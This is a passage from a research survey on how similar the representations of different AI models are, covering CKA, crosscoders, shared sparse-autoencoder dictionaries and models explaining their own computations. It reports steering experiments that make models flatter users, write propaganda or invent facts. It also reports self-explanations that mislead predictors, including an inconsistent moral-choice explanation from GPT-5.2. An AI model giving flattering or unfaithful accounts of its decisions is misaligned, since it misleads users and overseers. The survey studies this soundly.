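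The neighbour score correlated even more strongly (0.73) with a test of science questions, but not significantly with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huh and colleagues had earlier found that language models closer to a vision model also did better on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that images and text share knowledge about the world more than they share mathematical reasoning.

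They also give some reference points for these scores. On the Wikipedia images, the best pair of layers from DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.143, meaning they shared between one and two of every ten neighbours. Two vision models reached 0.538, and two language models about 0.5. With better captions, some separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, scored lower than these models, so a modest score is evidently compatible with a useful connection between two representations.

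Together, these studies provide stronger support for the claim that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours than for any broader claim. Vision and language models still agree only partly, and how much they agree depends on the items, the captions and how the activations are prepared.

### What a high score licenses

A high score supports the claim that two models arrange the tested items alike in the respect that the measure compares, but not that they use this arrangement in the same way. A low score does not show that they compute different things. If a network doubles the activity of one unit and the next layer halves its weight on that unit, the output stays the same but the distances between items change. Shi and colleagues found such differences in small linear networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. In theory, the best solutions to this task all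 give the same output. Yet under plain training, none of the 48 pairs of networks met the test for close agreement at any sample size, whether the test used CKA, distances or neighbours. A penalty on large weights made the agreement reliable once there was enough data.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 14 models 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They then computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs of models.

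| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the models' "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| The same architectures before any training | 0.864 |
| The trained models, on all problems | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang found that, overall, models are more alike on problems they fail to solve than on problems they solve. Including two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters did not change this. If models became alike by representing the world correctly, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang think the pattern arises because models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they cannot solve, which leaves less room for them to differ in how they work.

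The results vary by benchmark. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science and by 0.084 for misconceptions, but only by 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems by 0.122. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work alike. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs testing.

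Usama and Chang located the decision by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. They define the decision as the first layer at which the probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 suggests that models take in a question similarly and then process it differently. This fits the stitching experiments reported by Huh and colleagues, in which early layers of vision networks are easier to exchange than later ones. But Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

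A probe trained on one model and applied to another predicted correctly in 66% of cases whether the second model would get the answer right, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all models had solved, and 5.5% on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved.

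Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. This is less surprising if a probe for correctness only detects that a problem is easy, since a model can choose an answer without representing that. The test therefore shows that shared information can go unused, but it provides little evidence about whether the models reason in the same way.

The result for untrained models casts more doubt on the usual reading of CKA. Untrained networks resembled each other more than trained ones did, so a shared architecture can produce a high score by itself. This also weakens the paper's other figures, which are uncalibrated. Each difficulty group had only about 200 problems, far fewer than the number of activation dimensions, and this can inflate CKA. The neighbour score is less affected by small samples, and it was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 against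 0.584.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied systems that predict what a simulated robot will see after each action. All had the same kind of predictor but received images through different vision models. They used the most reliable predictor as a reference and measured how many neighbours the others shared with it. Predictors that used larger versions of the reference's vision model were the most similar, and one that used the older network ResNet was the least similar. Measuring what a model can do with another's activations gives more direct evidence than counting shared neighbours.

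In a maze, however, the reference reached its goal every time, the larger versions in 72 to 74% of trials, and the ResNet system in 76%. Greater similarity did accompany greater success in an object-pushing task, where the ResNet system succeeded only 26% of the time and the larger versions 88 to 90%. Shared neighbours do not establish that one system can plan with another's states, so Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together, using small neural networks as connecting layers. Several pairs of good predictors still planned well, though some of the translation may have happened in the connecting layers.

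### What would predict a successful explanation

None of these studies had one model explain a concept to another and then tested whether the receiver could use it. Such experiments are needed to find out whether similarity predicts the quality of an explanation. The results so far do suggest what a useful measure would have to do.

A measure of whether two models share a particular concept would have to focus on the distinction that the concept draws, because an average can hide the one difference that matters, as in Fodor and Lepore's example of the tiger. If two models have the same neighbours for 990 of 1,000 items, their average overlap is at least 0.99, even if they disagree completely about the other ten. The test items should therefore include many cases in which rival versions of the concept lead to different answers.

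The measure also needs to depend on which model is the sender, because explaining may be much easier one way than the other. CKA, Procrustes distance and the neighbour score as defined above give the same result in both directions. In the depot, for example, a crate's supplier determines its kind of fruit, but the kind doesn't determine which of Bob's four suppliers sent it. If Alice uses one unit for the kind, Bob uses one unit per supplier, and all suppliers send equally many crates, linear CKA is 0.58 whichever model is the sender. Stitching would reveal the difference, because a layer can turn Bob's activations into Alice's but can't turn Alice's into Bob's.

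High overlap can also mean there is nothing left to explain, because a receiver that already sorts cases by the concept needs only its name. The interesting receivers are those that do not yet use the concept but could build it from what they have, as the garden's agent might build "eaten as dessert" from its existing concepts about food. One could train a probe on the receiver's activations and count how many labelled examples the probe needs to recognise the concept in new cases. A small number would suggest that the receiver could build the concept. But Usama and Chang's experiments show that a model may not use information that a probe can read, so one would also have to test whether the receiver can solve a task that depends on the concept.

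Overlap may be hardest to predict for rare concepts. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with models built to represent the meaning of text, and found that the two kinds of model agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. They attribute this to noise, which shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency. An average taken over common concepts could therefore overstate the overlap for a rare one, which is the kind most likely to need explaining.

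A fair test would fix the measure and apply it to many concepts and many pairs of models before the senders explain anything. It should also compare the measure with simpler predictors, such as how common the concept is and how capable the receiver is overall. If those predict equally well whether an explanation will succeed, measuring the representations doesn't improve the prediction.

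## Finding which concepts are shared and which belong to one model

Researchers have tried to list the concepts of several models in one dictionary and work out which entries each model uses, because a similarity score for two whole models doesn't show which concepts a sender can simply name and which it must explain.

### Turning activations into features

A layer can represent more properties than it has units, because the directions that stand for them need not be at right angles to each other. This makes single units hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use this common version:

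x̂ = W_dec · TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)) + b.

Here x is the layer's activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score, ReLU turns negative scores into zeros, and TopK keeps only the k highest. The decoder W_dec holds one vector per feature. It multiplies each remaining feature's vector by its score and adds the results. The constants b and c are learned, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible.

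Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features, with the vectors (1, 0) for "fruit", (0, 1) for "red" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "root". To score a feature, the encoder multiplies the feature's vector by the activations, unit by unit, and adds the results. If a cherry produces the activations (2, 1), the scores are 2 for fruit, 1 for red and −2 for root. The autoencoder keeps the two positive scores and uses them to recover the activations, 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) = (2, 1). A carrot that produces the activations (−1.2, −1.6) gets a positive score only for root. Three features fit into two units because they are never all active at once.

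Researchers describe each feature after it has been found, rather than choosing it in advance. They look at the text on which the feature is most active and write the description, usually with the help of a language model.

### One dictionary for two models

Autoencoders trained separately on two models produce two dictionaries, which someone then has to match. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. It computes one activation per feature from both models' activations on the same text, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder.

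The two models may divide the text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token, while the other splits it into "198" and "9". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends the shorter piece until both contain the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each.

To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors. For a feature i with vectors dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, the relative decoder norm is

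Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

In the table below, model A is the two-unit layer from the example and model B has three units.

| Feature | Vector in A | Vector in B | Relative decoder norm | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | Shared |
| Red | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 | Exclusive to A |
| Root | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0, ⅓) | 1 / (1 + ⅓) = 0.75 | In between |

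The cut-off between shared and exclusive features is a matter of convention. In tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as exclusive if its relative norm is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so "root" would be shared. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, use a slightly different formula. Its cut-off corresponds to a relative norm of 0.625, which would make "root" exclusive to A.

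The lengths are comparable only if both models' activations are on the same scale, since doubling B's activations would double the length of its vectors. Researchers therefore rescale the activations first. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also correct for the number of units in each model. They note that a crosscoder can't show which model made a feature active, because each feature has only one activation for all the models.

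### Why training favours shared features

A crosscoder is trained to reduce the total error over both models, with a limited number of features active at a time. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 1 in each model it helps reconstruct. A shared feature then reduces the total error by 2 and an exclusive feature by only 1, but each takes one place in the dictionary, so shared concepts tend to get places first.

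On artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every design they tried learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. When they trained a standard crosscoder on the language models Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean fully exclusive to Llama.

Other crosscoders can have the opposite problem, making shared features look exclusive to one model. Yu and colleagues note that this can happen when a crosscoder limits the number of active features with a penalty that grows with each feature's activation and the lengths of its vectors. They use a version that directly limits how many features are active.

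One way to find more features exclusive to one model is to set some features aside as shared. These have the same vector in both models and a lower penalty, so they absorb what the models have in common and leave the rest of the dictionary free to represent differences. Chaudhari and colleagues used this design on two small language models trained on the same text, a dense model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts.

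They adopted this design because a standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their vectors pointed in unrelated directions in the two models. But a difference in direction is weak evidence against sharing, because two models trained from scratch don't share a coordinate system. Requiring the same vector in both may therefore exclude real matches.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder instead reserves some features for each model. The main version has a dictionary of 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and the remaining 90% shared. A feature reserved for A has no vector in B, so its relative norm is exactly 1 and B's errors don't influence it. Exclusive features no longer compete with shared ones, but the engineer now sets their number, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ.

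### Comparing models from different makers

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. Each comparison used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. They then tested features by steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

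| Model | Exclusive feature | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square, which Qwen normally declines to discuss | A more truthful answer |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses even to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts the protected text, but mostly invents it |

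The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Communist Party. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but not the copyright feature, so the method can find differences that nobody was looking for.

To check that a feature was exclusive, they trained a stitching layer independently of the crosscoder and used it to map the feature's vector into the other model. They steered both models, and a language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, and all the features in the table scored 5. In a further test with 30 prompts per feature, the two political features had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.

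A feature can score 5 even if the other model has the concept. A random sample of features with this score included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years in Qwen. Qwen very likely has a concept of a hiking trail. Jiralerspong and Bricken agree, and claim only that the other model has no directly corresponding direction. The other model might spread the concept over several features or compute it in another way.

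Their results also contain likely false positives. Both reserved sets had features for general safety topics, such as instructions for hacking, even though both models refused such requests in similar ways. Of the 6,553 features reserved for each model, 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had a description that fitted them well. From these, a language model flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's for closer study, and most concerned general safety.

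The error rate for real models is unknown because nobody has a correct list of their concepts to check against. The artificial data had such a list, with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The dedicated design found more of these 102 than the standard crosscoder or the design with reserved shared features, but it usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because, in a safety check, missing a difference is worse than investigating a false one. The same trade-off suits a sender, because explaining something the receiver already knows (a false positive) is better than using a name that means nothing to the receiver (a missed difference).

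### Dictionaries for four models

Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary of 32,768 features for four language models (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3) with one to two billion parameters each. In their system, SharedSAE, each model has its own encoder and decoder. All four models score the features for the same text, and the 128 with the highest combined scores become active.

During training, the scores are put on a common scale before they are added, since Gemma's would otherwise make up about 93% of the total. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone selects the features, so that each model can later use the dictionary without the others. The training also rewards reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' features.

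Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with two earlier systems, first built for models of images and other media. In universal sparse autoencoders (USAE), one randomly chosen model encodes each batch of data and all the models decode it. Like SharedSAE, SPARC selects features by the models' combined scores, but it doesn't balance the vote or account for the size of each model's activations. All systems in the table were trained on the four language models.

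| System | Variance explained when each model selects alone | Features that all four models select for the same text, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate autoencoder for each model | 0.831 | Not applicable |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 58.9 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 49.5 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 49.2 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the quality of separate autoencoders. SPARC's low average is mostly due to Gemma, which scored 0.251 while the other three scored between 0.727 and 0.747. Ognev and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and had to write their own version of USAE because its code was not available. They counted common features for USAE and SPARC after shorter training runs than they used for the reconstruction scores, so training time may explain part of the gap in the last column.

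About 59 of the 128 features are shared, which is far more than the 3 or so expected by chance but still less than half. But the shared features carry most of the information. Reconstructing the models from them alone explains 0.725 of the variance, compared with 0.803 for all 128.

The models look more alike over a longer stretch of text. Ognev and colleagues counted a feature as used by a model if the model selected it for at least 0.1% of 100,000 tokens. Of the features, 10,776 met this threshold in all four models, 1,650 in two or three, 1,144 in only one, and about 19,000 in none.

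The training itself produces some of this agreement. In an earlier version of SharedSAE, removing the reward for reconstructing one model from another lowered the typical correlation between two models' activations of the same feature from 0.874 to 0.698. Much of the agreement remained, but selecting features by a joint vote probably produced some of it.

### Differences that come from the tool

The main objection to these dictionaries is that the features may depend on the autoencoder as much as on the model. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Ognev and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random seeds. A feature that appears in only one of two models' dictionaries may therefore reflect the autoencoder's random seed rather than a difference between the models.

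Ognev and colleagues measured how much the seed alone changes an autoencoder's features. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen3 from different seeds and matched each feature to the one in the other autoencoder whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.45 for autoencoders trained on two different models. The 0.45 should be judged against 0.77 rather than 1, because autoencoders trained on the same model also differ. The gap suggests that changing the model has an effect beyond that of changing the seed, although the 0.77 comes from a single pair of autoencoders.

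One reply to the objection is that a shared dictionary avoids the problem of matching separate ones, because all the models use the same features from the same training run. SharedSAE's typical correlation between models is 0.785 even when each model selects features on its own. This answers the objection for shared features but helps less with exclusive ones, because another training run might have produced a different set of them.

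A second reply is that the most prominent exclusive features recur across training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main comparison of Llama and Qwen three times.

| Exclusive feature | Model | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | 3 of 3 |
| Status of Taiwan | Qwen | 2 of 3 |
| Status of Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 of 3 |
| China's lending to poorer countries | Qwen | 2 of 3 |
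| American exceptionalism | Llama | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | 1 of 3 |
| Native American history | Llama | 1 of 3 |

The broad feature is therefore probably not an accident of one run, but many of the narrower ones could be. Even the match in the first row is loose, because the second run's feature description covered authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones.

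A third reply is to test the feature by steering. If adding a vector reliably makes Qwen write propaganda, the vector has an effect in Qwen regardless of which tool found it. But this doesn't show that the other model lacks an equivalent. A feature may appear exclusive to one model for several reasons, and each needs its own control.

| Why a feature might wrongly appear exclusive | Control |
|---|---|
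| The random seed | Repeat the training and keep only features that return |
| Too little text | Check the feature again on a larger sample |
| Space reserved for exclusive features gets filled anyway | Run the method on two copies of one model, where every exclusive feature is an error |
| The other model represents the concept differently | Train a probe to find the concept in the other model's activations |

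The second control makes a large difference. Ognev and colleagues sorted SharedSAE's features using 20,000 tokens, then again using 100,000. Of the features that only one model had seemed to use, 22% still belonged to one model with 100,000 tokens, 36% turned out to be shared, and 42% were now too rare to count. Of the features that all four models used, 92% stayed in that group.

For the third control, rotating one copy's activations would prevent the crosscoder from matching the copies unit by unit. The artificial data come close to this test because the second simulated model's concepts are transformed versions of the first's, but the simulated models are much simpler than a language model. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that their method can struggle when comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, so it might also struggle with near-copies.

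A probe could find a concept in the other model even if that model never uses it, so a further control would compare what a feature does in each model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) introduces such a measure to compare stages in the training of one model. The paper estimates how much the model's preference for a correct word over a wrong one would change if a feature were set to zero. Dividing the size of this effect at one stage by the sum over all stages gives the relative indirect effect, which has the same form as the relative decoder norm. For example, if removing a feature has an effect of 0.6 in one model and 0.2 in another, the first model's share is 0.75, even if the feature's decoder vectors are equally long in both models.

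In a test of grammar, a feature for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after a model had trained on one, four and 286 billion tokens. The feature was much less important for this task at the middle stage than at the other two. The measure applies only to the task that researchers choose, but they could use it to check whether two models rely equally on a shared feature.

### What a dictionary gives a sender

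The sender can refer to a shared feature by its number in the dictionary, and the receiver's decoder supplies the corresponding vector. The receiver may still use the concept differently. Ognev and colleagues scored features on how they relate to a model's input and output, and these scores correlated only moderately between models, at 0.52 and 0.48.

A concept without a shared feature has to be built from other shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with directions they had found in Llama without the crosscoder, including one for flattering the user. No feature matched this direction closely, with a highest cosine similarity of 0.38 (identical directions score 1). They took the ten closest shared features, weighted them by similarity and added up the corresponding vectors in Qwen. In the sample answers, Qwen then flattered users much as Llama did.

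A combination that works as a vector may be useless as a description. A direction for making things up also transferred, and both models invented Nobel Prize winners. But the features closest to that direction had descriptions such as formal or technical writing, corporate or legal language, and numbered lists. A receiver given only these descriptions could hardly guess the concept.

An existing dictionary can also be used for a new model. Ognev and colleagues left out each of their four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, this gave 97.9% of the quality of an autoencoder made for that model alone. The existing names could then be used for the new model, but because the dictionary is fixed, a concept found only in that model would get no entry.

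A student doesn't necessarily acquire a feature by learning from a model that has it, either. Yu and colleagues studied a form of distillation in which a student writes answers and a teacher scores every token. In two of their comparisons, the teacher had 42 and 30 features that were mainly its own, meaning that the teacher accounted for more than half of the total length of their vectors. The student's share of that length was 0.19 both before and after training, so there was no sign that it had acquired these features. The crosscoder's bias toward shared features may have hidden others that belonged to the teacher.

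## Explaining a concept in words or by examples

When a sender and receiver share no dictionary of features, the sender has to describe its concept in words or give examples of it. If shared concepts make explaining easier, a model should describe the internal states of a similar model better than those of a dissimilar one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several language models to describe what happens inside one of them, Llama-3.1-8B.

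### Describing another model's features

Li and colleagues started from features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B, each with a short English description of the text that activates it. For example, a good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" is "city names". They inserted each feature's vector into an explaining model where a word would normally go, and trained that model to write the description. They left the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged.

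The explaining models were a copy of the target, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B from another company, and two close relatives of the target. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B, a linear projection first converted the vector into the explaining model's space. This projection normally started from random values and was trained along with the rest of the model. In one version for Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers fitted it beforehand on web text to bring the converted activations as close as possible to the larger model's activations for the same text.

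To score a description, they gave it to another model, which used it to predict how active the vector would be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. They tested features left out of training and whole activations, a kind of vector the explaining models had not been trained on.

| Explaining model | New features | Whole activations |
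|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection fitted beforehand | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection started at random | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| No model, only the description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |

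All the trained models did fairly well on new features, so a model from another family can learn to read the kind of vector it was trained on. On whole activations, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B did worse than looking up the most similar training feature, probably because they had learned a conversion that worked for autoencoder features and little else. Llama's larger size did not make up for this, but fitting the projection beforehand nearly tripled its score.

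The target also needed less training to describe itself. With 1,024 examples per layer (0.8% of the full set), it reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, while Qwen3-8B reached 46% of its own final score, which was lower than the target's.

Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, meaning that a model trained to explain its own computations explains them more accurately than other models can. But Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as the target and very similar training, scored within half a point of it, so the advantage seems to depend more on similarity to the target than on being the same model.

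They also report that descriptions get better as the explaining model's activations become more similar to the target's. One of their similarity measures multiplies the two models' activations unit by unit, and gives about 97% for Llama-3-8B and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. Unlike CKA and Procrustes distance, this measure is sensitive to rotation, so two models trained from scratch would probably score near zero even if they shared all their concepts. The correlation is good evidence that a shared coordinate system helps one model explain another, but it doesn't show how much shared concepts help.

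A repeat of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target suggests that skill at explaining also matters. Here a language model compared each description with the reference description. A version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

In two further tasks, the explaining model predicted the target's behaviour. In the first, the target answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explaining model predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In the second, Li and colleagues replaced some of the target's activations for a text such as "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model predicted the output. The figures are percentages of exactly correct predictions.

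| Target | Explaining model | Hint removed | Activations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 41.7 |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Without training, however, Qwen3-8B was right about its own reaction to hints in only 8.9% of cases.

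Reading its internal state may account for only a small part of a model's advantage in predicting itself. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for the second task without showing it the new activations, it still predicted its own output in 59.9% of cases, more often than Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's output with the activations. A model may predict itself well mainly because it would give the same answers to the same questions.

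These experiments are better evidence about reading another model than about teaching one. The explaining models learned to describe unfamiliar vectors in familiar English, but they never had to learn a new concept. The model that scored the descriptions did apply them to new text, as a receiver would, but it already had the concepts in a description like "city names". Even the best descriptions left a lot out, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in a vector's activity.

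### Predicting a model from its explanations

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps a different model predict what the sender will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to choose between two answers, such as whether or not a patient has heart disease, and to explain each choice. Five models then predicted the choice in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. For most of the datasets, the two cases differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. The score is

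(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For instance, if the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations have removed a quarter of the errors.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues also had the sender's choice explained by outside models that had behaved the same way on that question. The sender's own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the outside model was stronger. They conclude that a model has some information about its own decisions that an observer cannot get from its behaviour.

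Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, on principle, it doesn't take active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the men and women switched places.

In this study, explanations from one model helped a different model with new cases, as a successful explanation of a concept should. However, they conveyed how the sender weighs features such as age and chest pain, and the predictors already had those concepts. The study is good evidence that a model can be the best source on its own decisions, but it does not test whether that model can also find a message that makes up for a concept the receiver lacks.

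### Teaching with chosen examples

When the receiver has no words for a concept, the sender can try giving examples. In *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System*, Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije (2023) designed a task in which one agent, the Teacher, has to explain a concept to another, the Student, using only examples. Each agent has its own database about academic conferences, organised by its own ontology. The concept is a role, such as author, reviewer or member of a programme committee.

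In each round, the Teacher gives the Student one person who has the role and one who doesn't, choosing people who appear in both databases. The Student replies with a list of everyone it now takes to have the role. Only the Teacher finds out how good this reply was, so the Student cannot learn the concept by trial and error.

The fruit case shows how much the choice of examples matters. Suppose the shop's agent is teaching its category "Fruit" to the garden's agent. If it starts with plum as a positive example and carrot as a negative one, the garden's agent can settle on its own category "Fruit" and misclassify tomatoes. Adding rhubarb as a positive example and tomato as a negative one rules out every category the garden's agent has and every combination of them. From these four examples, the garden's agent can tell that it needs a new distinction, but not which one.

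Kondylidis and colleagues study a less demanding case. The Student has to find the right category among those it already has, because they count a concept as understood when both agents interpret it using equivalent classes in their own ontologies. Their agents managed this after only a few rounds.

The experiments also suggest that the examples that seem most informative are more likely to mean different things to the two agents, possibly because both databases are incomplete. An example may appear to exclude many candidate categories only because the Student's database lacks an entry for that person. If so, a sender with little information about its receiver might do better with several ordinary examples than with one that seems decisive.

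### Arguing until both agents agree

In *A Computational Model for Mutual Intelligibility in Argumentation-Based Multiagent Systems* (Adrian, 2019), both agents can change what their words mean, whereas a Teacher keeps its concept fixed and the Student adapts to it. This doctoral thesis, supervised by Plaza, builds on the idea that agents can find disagreements by applying each other's rules to their own examples.

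The thesis distinguishes several kinds of disagreement. If two agents use different words for one concept, or one word for two concepts, they only need to change a word. If one concept is narrower than the other, or the two only partly overlap, the agents have to build a new concept. They first determine which examples it should cover. Then one agent proposes a rule that picks out those examples, and the other can respond with a counter-argument.

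The shop and the garden could resolve their overlap by creating three categories. The first would cover plums, cherries, grapes and oranges, the second rhubarb, and the third tomatoes, cucumbers and pumpkins. Neither agent would lose its old concept of "Fruit", because the shop could express its version by combining the first two categories and the garden could express its own by combining the first and third.

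Adrian compared two strategies. Agents using the systematic strategy compare all their concepts when they meet and resolve every disagreement at once. Agents using the lazy strategy name new examples as they come up, and argue only when they name an example differently. In experiments in several fields of application, agents using either strategy resolved every type of disagreement without having to exchange large amounts of information.

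The lazy strategy seems well suited to agents that will work together only briefly, because they argue only about distinctions that their task requires. Under either strategy, the quality of the examples limits the quality of the agreement.

### Concepts from a chess program

People already have names for conference roles and fruit. The chess program AlphaZero is a harder test, because it learned by playing against itself, without human games or instruction, and came to play better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that go beyond what human players know. They kept only those that a second network could learn from examples.

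They then taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, using chess positions that illustrate each one. All four got better at solving these positions. Each had won a world championship title in classical or blitz chess, so they were stronger than most grandmasters.

This study is relevant to explanation between machines because it used a second network as a trial receiver. The researchers discarded concepts that examples could not convey to that network before spending the players' time on them. A sender could screen concepts the same way with a model similar to its intended receiver, if one is available.

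Schut and colleagues' study shows that a learner can acquire a concept from a machine through examples when neither has a word for it. It does not show that most of AlphaZero's concepts can be taught, because the researchers deliberately removed those that the second network could not learn. Four players are also too few to show how well others would do.

The learners' level probably mattered as well. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) discusses the study using the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can grasp some things only with help. AlphaZero's concepts were more likely to be within reach of world champions than of other players. Similarly, the same examples might teach one receiving AI system a great deal and another nothing.

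### Coining a word

Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and machines coin new words for concepts that only one side has. They concede that any concept might be describable at length in existing words. But repeating a long description every time would slow communication, and the description would be hard to combine with other words. English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" because they have the short word "house".

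Hewitt and colleagues also think a new word discourages false assumptions. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that the model's category probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has found yet.

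A coined word shortens a message only if the receiver already knows the concept, so someone has to teach it first. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. They added each word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it. They used 2,100 training examples per concept, each with an ordinary question, a request for the new kind of answer, and a response with the intended property, such as flattery or a length of one sentence.

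None of the training examples defined the coined word, but Gemma could often describe it when asked. For a word that stood for deliberately wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers lack complete, coherent or meaningful content. Hewitt and colleagues checked the descriptions by putting them into new prompts in place of the coined word. They measured how far each wording moved Gemma's answers from their usual form towards the training examples, where 100% means the answers matched the examples on average.

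| Wording in the prompt | Average over seven concepts |
|---|---|
| The coined word | 92% |
| A longer description | 83% |
| The best of Gemma's one-word synonyms | 39% |
| The first of Gemma's one-word synonyms | 25% |

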